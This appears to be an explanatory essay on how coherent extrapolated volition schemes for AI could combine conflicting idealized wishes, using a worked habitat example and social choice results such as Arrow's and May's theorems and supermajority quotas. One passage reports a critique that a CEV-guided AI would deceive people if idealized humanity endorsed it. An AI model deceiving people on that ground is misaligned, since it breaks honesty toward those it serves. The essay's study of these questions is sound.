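# How extrapolated-volition schemes act when idealized wills conflict: coherence thresholds and aggregation rules

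## What must be settled when idealized wills conflict

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if she were better informed, had more time to reflect, and were closer to the person she wishes to be. The term comes from work on artificial intelligence. People often make requests based on mistakes, and a very powerful AI that carried out those requests to the letter could do great damage. Some writers have therefore proposed that such an AI should serve the wishes people would have without those mistakes. But two people may learn everything relevant, think for as long as they like, and still want different things. The designer then needs a rule for when the AI acts and whose wish prevails.

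### What one person would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates extrapolated volition with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. His helper knows that it is in box B. If the helper gives him box A, Fred gets what he asked for but is disappointed. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual request his decision, and what he would have asked for his volition.

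In that case Fred's aim stays fixed and only his information changes. In Yudkowsky's other case, the aim itself changes. Fred decides to kill Steve, whom he hates, and rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yet Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky construes Fred's volition as excluding the killing, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The correction comes from Fred's own standards about what sort of person to be.

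Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes three ways to idealize a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control. The page traces the idea to older work in ethics, including reflective equilibrium and ideal-advisor theories. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ideal-advisor theories identify a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would recommend.

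Yudkowsky did not want people to overrule each other on the basis of extrapolated wishes. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He thought an AI would call for different precautions.

### From one person to humankind

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the extrapolated volitions of humankind where they cohere, which roughly means strong agreement without strong disagreement. The AI should model people as they would be had they "grown up farther together", with all the influence they would have on one another, rather than as they would be after thinking alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, illustrates coherence with paperclips and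 pizza toppings. Nearly everyone, once idealized, would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips (the stock case of a machine pursuing a trivial goal at any cost), so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them. The page presents CEV as a target for when designers can reliably give an AI very complicated goals, and advises against it for a first attempt.

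Part of the motive for including everyone is fairness. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." He asked the reader to imagine that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI and honestly fear ruining the future through some error they cannot see. They would reject advice to adopt their critics' values, but they might accept advice to extrapolate everyone's wishes, including their own. They would give the same advice to an atheist American programmer whose values appalled them. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow it himself. He also hoped that including everyone would give people less reason to fight over who writes the code.

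However, giving everyone an equal vote leaves open what they vote on, how many votes it takes to act, and whether strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that how programmers do it matters.

CEV also cannot resolve conflicts by appealing to an independent account of what is good. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes CEV on this point, arguing that because its test of correctness is still what humanity would want, the AI would deceive if idealized humanity endorsed some kindly deception. Whether or not this objection succeeds, when the wishes diverge, the designer has only the wishes and some procedure for combining them.

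### Why idealization can leave conflict

Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect less disagreement among idealized people than among actual ones. Some quarrels come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have or would not want counted. He also suggested that goodwill accumulates while hatred cancels out. Two hostile peoples wish each other opposite things, but the wishes of a Gandhi and a Martin Luther King reinforce each other. Still, he allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and insisted that the procedure must not force agreement where none exists. Nobody has extrapolated the volition of a real population, so people can only argue about how much conflict would remain.

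Differences in basic values might survive idealization. Arbital grants that human beings probably do not all embody the same underlying moral questions, in which case two people can reason faultlessly to different answers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and denies that people's various moralities are built on a shared human core. It disputes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist listen to each other's rational arguments and discover that they shared a single extrapolated volition all along. If there is no shared core, more facts and more time could refine people's moralities without bringing them any closer together.

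*Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, but this is a working premise, not a finding. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill take a middle position in Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think the most likely route to a very good future is partial moral convergence, combined with trade or compromise over the remaining disagreements. On that view, the plan includes some procedure for handling disagreement from the start.

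Scarcity can produce conflict even between people with identical values. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined two people who each want at least one apple. They have no disagreement if there are two apples, but may well have one if there is only one apple, and knowing more would not give them another. In a similar case on Arbital, two people want juice and the helper can carry only one kind. The helper should bring a kind they both like, if there is one. Otherwise, Arbital's suggestion is to find a juice that one likes and the other can tolerate, and to flip a coin or do something similar to decide who gets their preference. Even a coin flip is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision.

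Abundance removes much of this conflict. Sarma pointed out that with enough resources, people who go on disagreeing can live side by side, as many already do. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes a stronger claim: the universe is enormous and most people's non-moral preferences concern how their own lives go, so conflicts will mostly arise where different people can be allowed to live differently.

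That reply works for wishes about one's own life, but people also have wishes about how others live. A comment beneath Arbital's page observes that many people care about the world at large, and that these wishes almost necessarily compete because satisfying any of them uses resources. Yudkowsky worried about a selfish majority that would let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. Giving the minority who object a comfortable home elsewhere would not address their objection. Social choice theorists use the word "meddlesome" for preferences that intrude on another person's private sphere. The word suggests that a good rule would ignore such preferences, but a rule that ignored every wish about what somebody else does would ignore objections to torture in a private simulation as well as objections to a neighbour's reading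 habits.

### What every scheme has to specify

Social choice theory is the general study of such problems. Its standard framework, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, has a set of individuals, a set of alternatives, information about how each individual regards the alternatives, and a rule that turns this information into a collective result. A scheme for an AI also needs a default that applies if the rule selects no action.

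People disagree about whose volitions should be extrapolated. Arbital proposes all living humans, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out other mammals, partly because the volitions of living humans can still protect animals if people would care about them on reflection, while giving animals a vote at the start might lock in a mistake. Arbital acknowledges that the same reasoning would let the AI's builders count only themselves. It replies that "everyone now alive" is a simple line that includes everyone in the present political process, so people could naturally settle on it without a fight. A comment beneath the page disputes this by listing alternatives: every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, the people who would have existed in future generations, or the living weighted by their current influence.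 A simple line does help people reach agreement, but those it excludes have little reason to treat its simplicity as decisive.

The list of options matters because a rule can select only from that list, so a compromise can't win unless someone has thought to include it. The default matters because it can favour one side. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and otherwise nothing happens, people who prefer the status quo need only a little over a third to block it. Sometimes there is a good reason to favour one side, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, but people still have preferences about the default, as they do about any other outcome.

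Information about preferences comes in two main kinds. A ranking records only order, for example, that Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A measure of strength records the order and also how much she prefers one drink to another. Strength can't be inferred from a ranking, because Ann's order is the same whether she slightly prefers tea or detests everything else.

The choice between them has mathematical consequences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule working from rankings alone can meet all of the following conditions:

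- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
- It settles the order of any two options by looking only at how people rank those two.
- It gives no single person the power to dictate every result.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule can meet all five of Arrow's conditions if at least one of three kinds of comparison between people is meaningful. One may compare levels (Ann is better off than Bob), units (Ann gains twice what Bob loses), or positions relative to a meaningful zero (Ann is above the line and Bob below it). Arrow himself thought that comparing different people's utilities had no meaning, and anyone who builds a rule on such comparisons has to say where they come from. Elections have a practical reason to use only rankings,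 since voters can seldom report more. An AI with a detailed model of each mind might learn how strongly each person wants something compared with her own other wishes, but it would not necessarily have a common scale for everyone.

The aggregation rule is a function from all this information to a decision, and even small cases allow many such rules. Three people voting for or against one proposal can produce eight combinations of votes, so if the group's decision can be yes, no or a tie, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. Majority rule is one of them, and the dictatorship of a particular voter is another. Choosing among them requires a further standard. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum for the point that social choice seems unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them, and how to aggregate them.

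### A hundred people and one habitat

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A hundred idealized people share a large habitat and have three plans for it. Plan A develops all of it, plan B develops half, and plan C opens it to visitors. The default is to leave the habitat alone. Each score shows how much better or worse one person in the group finds a plan than the default.

| Group | A: develop all | B: develop half | C: open to visitors | Default: leave alone |
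|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 people | +4 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 10 people | −20 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 30 people | −1 | +4 | +1 | 0 |

The sixty want as much development as possible. The thirty want half the habitat developed but would prefer no development to losing all of it. The ten welcome visitors, mildly dislike plan B, and regard plan A as a disaster.

The sixty rank the outcomes A, B, C, default. The ten rank them C, default, B, A, and the thirty rank them B, C, default, A. These rankings leave out much of the information in the table. The ten and the thirty both put plan A last, but the rankings don't show that each of the ten minds it twenty times as much as each of the thirty. The ten would have the same ranking if their −20 were a −3.

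The full table therefore rests on the strong assumption that a point means the same for everybody. On that assumption, each of the ten loses five times as much from plan A as each of the sixty gains. Multiplying every score by ten would only change the unit, but multiplying the scores of the ten alone would change the claim about how much they care.

The table records only gains and losses, so the hundred people may start at different levels of welfare. If *W*(*x*) is a person's welfare under plan *x* and *W*(*d*) is her welfare under the default, her score is *W*(*x*) − *W*(*d*). Adding a constant to her welfare under every outcome does not change her score. A person with a zero in the last column may therefore be thriving or miserable, and the table does not show who is worst off.

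To keep the example simple, the AI has also finished extrapolating and is certain of the scores, there is only one habitat, the plans exclude each other, and nobody can pay anybody else to accept a loss. The scores do not show people's reasons for them. The −20 might stand for damage to the lives of the ten, who may depend on the habitat as it is, or for a moral objection to what the others would do there. Some rules treat those two cases alike, and others need to tell them apart. Even with every score known and agreed, defensible rules select different outcomes for these hundred people.

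## Setting a threshold for acting only on agreement

Under CEV, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere. Yudkowsky has explained that this does not predict that they will. The designer still has to specify what counts as agreement and how much is enough. In 2004 Yudkowsky described in some detail what counts, but he gave no number for how much is enough. He soon stopped regarding these rules as part of the AI's first procedure, though anyone who wants an AI to act on agreement will need something like them.

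### What raises and lowers coherence

Under Yudkowsky's rules, coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree. It also rises when people hold their wishes more firmly, whether through stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, so a calm, well-considered view can add as much to coherence as a strong feeling.

Coherence differs from a majority vote because the strength of preferences matters. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He did not say how strong the smaller group's preference must be. If strengths simply add up, the 10% prevail once each of them cares more than six times as much as each of the 60%. If the AI also halves the weight of the larger group's preference because it is muddled, the threshold falls to three times as much.

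Arbital applies the same reasoning to animals. Few people living alongside a superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small part of the population that strongly opposes it should be decisive. An animal-rights activist therefore has no need to seize control of the AI. This argument depends on a guess that the majority has only a weak interest in the matter. If many people cared deeply about hunting, for example, the activist could be less confident that the AI would protect animals.

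Muddle is self-contradiction within a person's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. Spread is unpredictability in what a person's extrapolated volition would be, as when the AI can only assign a 30% chance to someone wanting a banana. A volition can have a lot of muddle and no spread, for example if the AI can predict with certainty that the man in Yudkowsky's example will complain either way.

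Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase spread if she has not decided what sort of person to become, because millions of later decisions may depend on that choice. It can also reduce spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

Yudkowsky also measured what he called distance: how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. Fred's rejection of his own plan to kill Steve is a medium-distance case. At a long distance, she would find the volition incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky called distance and his other two measures ad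 hoc and expected to replace them.

The AI can sometimes help despite muddle. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, but a helper could still offer him all three at once and see which he picks, work out which he would enjoy most, or let him choose for himself while she makes sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. She could also ask what he would want after learning that his preferences are circular, and use one of the other methods if his answer depends too much on how she explains this. Refusing him any pizza, or giving him green peppers because she likes them, would be less helpful.

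### Preventing something and steering toward something

Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The AI would need less consensus when people want to avoid a narrower range of possible futures, and more when they want to bring about a narrower range.

Distance, muddle and spread also weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that anyone today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

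It makes sense to require more agreement for steering people into a narrow slice of the future than for ruling one out, because a mistake in steering would lose them every other future, while a mistake in ruling out would lose them only that slice.

However, preventing something still requires action. To protect the cheesecakes, the AI has to stop people who want to destroy them, so a fairly weak consensus can justify real interference. Yudkowsky listed ordinary practices that might one day horrify people, such as sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools, to show that moral views may change a great deal. But if a warning from distant future selves needs little agreement behind it, an AI might close the schools for reasons no living person could understand.

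Whether the rule allows this depends on whether "a future with schools in it" is a narrow slice of possible futures. It sounds narrow because schooling is one practice among thousands, but very wide because nearly every future that resembles the present contains schools. A designer who adopts the asymmetric rule therefore needs a way to measure how wide a set of futures is before she can apply it.

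### When the AI cannot read the answer

The AI must distinguish disagreement among people from its own uncertainty about what they would want. If sixty people would clearly want one thing and forty would clearly want another, it has found disagreement, but if it can't work out what they would want, it doesn't yet know whether they agree.

Yudkowsky specified that when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI "does not guess." It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely."

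Some spread comes from decisions that people have not made yet. Where an extrapolation could settle in several different places, Yudkowsky wrote, the AI should keep the good-enough paths open and wait, rather than choose among them itself. If the AI in the habitat example were unsure how much development the hundred people would finally want, that uncertainty would be a reason to avoid plan A, because visitors can leave again but a developed habitat may be impossible to restore. Keeping options open can also require action. If the habitat were drying out, the AI would have to water it to preserve the choice.

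The AI does not need certainty about each person, because predictions about a whole population can be more reliable than predictions about any one member. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and he thought this might be good enough to work with. Whether it is depends on the designer's threshold. The proposition would almost certainly pass if she required 75% agreement, but the AI could not tell whether it would pass if she required 80%.

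The AI can ignore a local failure of agreement, such as disagreement about pizza toppings. Arbital also covers the case where agreement fails everywhere. If the AI can't find even a common wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, the designers have probably construed volition in a silly way and should rethink it. But they should not make a dozen attempts, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

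This treats widespread disagreement as a sign of a faulty method. That is reasonable for paperclips, since hardly anyone expects a dispute about them. It is riskier where the designers merely hope for agreement, because a faithful extrapolation that revealed real conflict would look to them like a bug.

### A score for the habitat

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple score captures part of his account. It is a reconstruction for illustration, and he might well have rejected it:

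score of a plan = total support − *k* × total opposition

A plan's total support is the sum of the positive scores people give it, and its total opposition is the sum of the negative scores with the minus signs removed. The number *k* is the weight given to opposition. Setting it above 1 makes coherence easier to counter than to create. The AI carries out the highest-scoring plan only if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the habitat alone.

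| Plan | Support | Opposition | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: develop all | 240 | 230 | 10 | −450 | −910 | −1,370 |
| B: develop half | 240 | 20 | 220 | 180 | 140 | 100 |
| C: open to visitors | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Plan A has as much support as plan B, but the ten object to it so strongly that it does not win at any positive *k*. Plan B scores 240 − 20*k* and plan C scores 110, so B leads when *k* is below 6.5 and C leads when *k* is above that.

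With a threshold of 150, the AI develops half the habitat if *k* is 3 and does nothing if *k* is 5. With a threshold of 100, it develops half at *k* = 5 and opens the habitat to visitors at *k* = 7. The idea of acting only on agreement doesn't favour any of these settings, so a designer who chooses the threshold and *k* after seeing the table is choosing what the AI does.

The threshold also has to scale with the number of people. If two hundred people had the same preferences in the same proportions, every score would double, and plan B would pass at *k* = 5 with 280 points. A threshold of 1.5 points per person avoids this.

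A high *k* protects minorities but can also give them a veto. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%. Suppose that everyone in both blocs cares equally strongly. For every hundred people, the proposal then scores 80 − 20*k*, which is positive only when *k* is below 4, so setting *k* at 4 or more blocks it. But that setting also lets any fifth of the population block a proposal that everyone else supports equally strongly, such as abolishing a cruelty that the fifth enjoy.

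At *k* = 5 and a threshold of 150, the score also stops the AI from opening the habitat to visitors (Plan C), even though all hundred people would prefer that to leaving the habitat alone. Plan C is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, and it fails only because most people's support for it is mild. Yudkowsky's definition has the same feature, since it requires strong agreement. If the designer wants the AI to make small improvements that nobody opposes, she should add a separate rule for them.

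### Agreement depends on how the options are described

People may disagree about the details of a shared goal, or behave alike while having very different goals. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, considers a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies predict little about whether they are polite or arrogant from day to day, but much more about how they vote and which charities they support. If the four were asked to redesign the universe, their designs would differ completely, and almost every one of their paradises would be hell for the others.

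The post concludes that more extrapolation makes coherence harder. CEV is based on what people would want if they were closer to the people they wish to be, and people differ most in their large ideals. The post therefore suggests reversing the order by finding a coherent volition for humanity as it is, and only then extrapolating it.

Commenters questioned how much the everyday agreement shows. One pointed out that social pressure quickly makes people behave alike, while their values converge slowly if at all. If so, combining people's wishes before extrapolating them might preserve little more than good manners. Another reply was that an AI should model how people would respond to living in particular situations, which would give grand ideals much less influence. For example, a Marxist who learns what it would be like to live in her ideal society may want something closer to what her neighbours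 want.

The habitat shows how the wording can change the amount of agreement while everyone's preferences stay the same:

- All hundred people prefer at least one of the plans to leaving the habitat alone.
- Ninety prefer developing half of it to leaving it alone.
- Only sixty have the same favourite, plan A.

If the AI asks whether to do something with the habitat, it finds that everyone agrees. But "something" includes plan A, which ten people regard as a disaster. If the AI took that agreement as permission to choose the details, it would be deciding exactly what people disagree about.

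Yudkowsky's rule about narrow slices makes this problem worse in one respect. People agree more easily on a vague goal because it covers a wide slice of the future, and the rule also lets the AI pursue such a goal with less agreement. A designer could therefore get almost any plan started by describing it vaguely enough. Requiring the AI to check each specific step against people's wishes again before taking it could prevent this.

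Adding an option can matter as much as rewording one. Suppose the AI offers to toss a coin between plans B and C, and people value a gamble at the average of its outcomes. The sixty give the toss 1.5 points each, the thirty give it 2.5, and the ten give it 0. The toss has 165 points of support and no opposition, so it passes a threshold of 150 whatever *k* is, even at *k* = 5, where neither plan passes by itself.

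Arbital's coin flip over the juice works similarly. Both people would presumably rather take their chances than go without, so they agree on the procedure.

The habitat toss is less comfortable because, if the coin comes up B, each of the ten ends up two points worse off than if the AI had done nothing. An AI that checked for agreement again after the toss would then find too little agreement to proceed, and would stop. The designer has to decide whether consent to the gamble still binds people after they lose.

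### Whom inaction favours

A threshold favours whoever prefers the default. At *k* = 5 and a threshold of 150, the ten avoid losing a total of 20 points, while the other ninety forgo a total gain of 240.

The effect is clearer if the same hundred people start with one of the plans already in place and the AI counts gains and losses from there. Each person's new score for an outcome is her original score for it minus her original score for the existing plan. The table shows the alternative that scores best from each starting point.

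| Already in place | Best alternative | Support | Opposition | Score at *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Habitat left alone | B | 240 | 20 | 140 |
| C: open to visitors | B | 150 | 40 | −50 |
| B: half developed | C | 40 | 150 | −710 |
| A: all developed | B | 330 | 120 | −270 |

No alternative reaches 150, so whatever is already in place stays. In the last row, the ten are living with the outcome they dread. Moving to plan B would give them and the thirty 330 points and take only 120 from the sixty, but the AI keeps plan A because it counts that loss five times. A high *k* therefore protects the ten when the habitat starts out undeveloped, but blocks a change that would help them when it starts out developed.

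Yudkowsky's advice to listen carefully for "no" does not settle whether to keep plan A, because the ten object to keeping it and the sixty object to giving it up. To decide which objection deserves the extra weight, the designer needs a baseline that she can defend for some reason other than its being the status quo. One candidate is the habitat before anyone has changed it, but such a baseline may be hard to find on a planet that people have shaped for thousands of years.

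### Agreement as a matter of degree

The score treats agreement as a matter of degree, though one could instead treat it as all-or-nothing.

Coherence within a single person can also be treated as either a matter of degree or all-or-nothing. Someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay a little for each swap and end up with the item she started with, minus the money. If coherence comes in degrees, she becomes more coherent when she notices this and drops one of the preferences, even though other contradictions may remain. Extrapolation can then make people's wishes more coherent without removing every contradiction. On the stricter view, a set of preferences is either consistent or not, and nobody has shown how to measure the stages between.

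If the threshold admits only fully coherent wishes that everybody shares, an AI may find almost nothing to act on. Arbital rejects this standard because one can obviously help starving people by giving them pizza with toppings they currently like, even if their wishes do not fit together perfectly. Yudkowsky also described the variables that determine coherence as quantitative.

But if agreement comes in degrees, somebody has to choose a threshold, and small differences near it can have large effects. With a threshold of 150, plan B scores 152 at *k* = 4.4 and 148 at *k* = 4.6, so the AI develops half a habitat in the first case and nothing in the second. An error of a few points in reading people's minds would also change the outcome.

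A designer can soften the threshold by letting the amount of agreement determine how much the AI does. Yudkowsky's account partly does this, since more specific aims require more agreement. With modest agreement, the AI might act only to prevent disasters, and with overwhelming agreement it might pursue particular goals. This works best when the AI can act in small increments, and badly for choices such as whether to build a successor AI, where partial action may be impossible.

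### Acting on a partial ranking

Economists use a partial ordering to describe a group that agrees on only some comparisons. It ranks some pairs of options and leaves the rest open. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) proposed that an AI should follow the partial ordering on which society generally agrees, and they called any choice that contradicts this ordering a violation of "social alignment". They cited Arrow's theorem as a reason not to expect a complete ordering, which would rank every pair.

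Four outcomes make six pairs, and the hundred people all agree on only one pair. They would all rather open the habitat to visitors (plan C) than leave it alone. An AI that follows this partial ordering must not leave the habitat alone while plan C is available, but it may choose A, B or C, since no unanimous preference rules any of them out.

A threshold rule keeps the default in place unless the AI can show enough agreement to act. Korinek and Balwit's proposal instead uses agreement to rule options out, and it gives the default no special protection. In the habitat case, the default is the only outcome that unanimity excludes.

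Korinek and Balwit noted that one can extend the ordering by accepting near-universal agreement. They expected society to agree that saving lives is desirable, for example, even if a small fraction of people dissent. If 90% agreement is enough, the hundred people's shared ordering also places plan B above plan C and above leaving the habitat alone. That rules out C, even though nobody opposes it, but not A, because sixty people prefer A to everything else. The AI may then choose only between A and B, and the ordering doesn't rank one above the other. It makes no difference that ten people consider A a catastrophe, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly people hold their preferences.

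Requiring less than unanimity can also leave the group without a consistent ordering. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten options. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10. The second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Ninety percent of people then prefer option 1 to option 2, ninety percent prefer 2 to 3, and so on through 9 over 10, but ninety percent also prefer 10 to 1. An AI that refused to contradict any of these majorities could not choose, because ninety percent of people prefer some other option to each one. Unanimous preferences cannot form such a cycle if each person's own ranking is consistent.

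Larger groups generally agree on less, as Korinek and Balwit pointed out. The thirty people in the habitat agree on all six pairs. Adding the ten reduces the agreement to four pairs, and adding the sixty as well reduces it to one. CEV starts with all of humanity, so its unanimous ordering might contain very little.

Korinek and Balwit distinguished two situations in which society does not agree. Sometimes people agree to leave one another free, as when they let companies design products and compete within the law. A company that harms its rivals by building a better product may then violate no shared preference. In other cases, people will object whatever the AI does. Korinek and Balwit saw it as the task of governance to resolve those conflicts and establish a social preference where none yet exists. For the habitat, that means finding a way to choose between A and B while people still disagree.

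## Majority and supermajority rules

Voting is the most familiar way to choose between plans A and B when people still disagree. It doesn't require comparing how strongly different people want something, or giving opposition special weight. A designer who has only two options and knows only which one each person prefers has good reason to let the majority decide, although Yudkowsky wanted coherence to reflect more than the number of people on each side.

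### Two options

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them technical names, but they amount to this:

- The rule produces a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
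- A voter who switches to an option never hurts that option, and if there was a tie, she breaks it in the option's favour.

The proof is short for a hundred voters. If they split 50 to 50 and everyone switches sides, the count stays the same, so the result must be a tie under the third condition. If one person then changes her vote, the side with 51 wins under the fourth condition, and further votes for that side cannot change the result.

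Any rule other than majority rule breaks at least one of May's conditions. Extra votes for the programmers would break the second. Requiring two thirds of the votes for a change, and otherwise keeping the default, breaks the third, as does Yudkowsky's advice to make "no" easier than "yes". May's conditions also assume that votes record only which option a person prefers, so they can't show that majority rule is better than a rule that measures how much people care.

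The French mathematician Condorcet gave another argument for majorities in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each voter, independently of the others, is more likely than not to find it. A majority is then more reliable than any one voter. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This argument applies poorly to CEV. Its idealized people influence one another, so their judgments would not be independent. A hundred people who all follow the same few thinkers are only about as reliable as those few. There may also be no correct answer about how much of a habitat to develop.

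### Three options and a cycle

Condorcet also discovered what goes wrong when there are more than two options. Suppose three people must decide what to do with a valley.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | forest | lake | town |
| Bob | lake | town | forest |
| Cara | town | forest | lake |

Ann and Cara prefer the forest to the lake. Ann and Bob prefer the lake to the town. Bob and Cara prefer the town to the forest. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three would prefer another option.

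If majority preferences among three options form a cycle and the group votes on two of them first, the third option always beats the winner. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, and in an extrapolated-volition scheme that would be the AI or its programmer. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raised this problem for CEV and noted that an AI could break the cycle by also considering how strongly each person holds each preference.

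Voting on separate questions can fail in a similar way. Suppose a pond, an orchard and a pool all need water, but there is enough for only two. Ann wants the pond and the orchard, Bob wants the orchard and the pool, and Cara wants the pond and the pool. Each item wins by two votes to one, so the majority approves all three, which is impossible. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on such votes, examines a procedure that avoids this by taking the questions in sequence and following the majority on each unless earlier decisions force the opposite answer. Here, the first two items would get water and the third would not, so the order of the questions again decides the result.

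### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem limits how far a better way of counting rankings could avoid these problems, because with three or more options every such rule breaks at least one of his five conditions. Head-to-head majority voting breaks the requirement of a consistent collective ranking. An AI that has to act needs some way out of a cycle, and few people would accept a dictator instead.

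In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) drew the usual conclusion that AI systems that learn from many people's judgments can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only if the collective ranking of two options depends partly on how people rank other options.

The Borda count is a rule of this kind. It gives an option no points for each person who ranks it last, one point for each who ranks it second to last, and so on. In the habitat, plan B wins with 220 points, against 180 for A, 150 for C and 50 for the default. If plan C and the default are removed, however, A beats B by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the winner by adding or removing options that would not win themselves.

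The choice among these rules matters too. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, with the options relabelled here, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8), which is a cycle. Three respectable voting rules each give a different winner. The Borda count selects Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, the one for X over Y, and selects Y.

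### A quota high enough to prevent cycles

Requiring more than a bare majority can also stop cycles. A quota is the share of votes an option needs to replace the current one, and a supermajority rule sets the quota above one half. In the valley, two thirds of the voters back each step of the cycle, so any quota above two thirds would break it.

With *m* options, a quota above (*m* − 1)/*m* always prevents cycles. If there were a cycle through four options with a quota above three quarters, fewer than a quarter of the voters would fail to back each step. Together, these four groups would include less than the whole population, so at least one voter would back every step. That voter would prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth to the first, which no consistent ranking allows. A quota of (*m* − 1)/*m* or lower doesn't guarantee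 this, as the earlier cycle among ten options showed with a quota of 90%.

The quota needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of options. It is more than 90% for ten options and more than 99% for a hundred, which among a hundred people means all of them. Once there are at least as many options as people, only unanimity guarantees that no cycle can occur. An AI that could rearrange the world would have far more options than there are people, so a designer who insists on this guarantee must require unanimity, which lets any one person block change.

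The number of options matters less if they form an orderly space. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, studied continuous sets of options, such as all the ways to divide a budget among several uses. If people's preferences vary smoothly and favour mixtures over extremes, the required quota depends on the number of dimensions, meaning features that can vary independently. With *d* dimensions, the quota has to exceed *d*/(*d* + 1), which is two thirds for two dimensions and 90% for nine. This helps with budgets, but a future for humankind has so many independent features that the required quota would be close to unanimity.

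In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988) found conditions under which a much lower quota prevents cycles in any number of dimensions. They acknowledged that cycles can occur under any quota short of 100% if preferences are unrestricted, so they made two assumptions. First, in the simplest case, each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Second, roughly, people's ideal points thin out gradually from a single central mass, without separate camps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later relaxed both assumptions and showed that the mean voter's favourite option is still unbeatable under a 64% rule.

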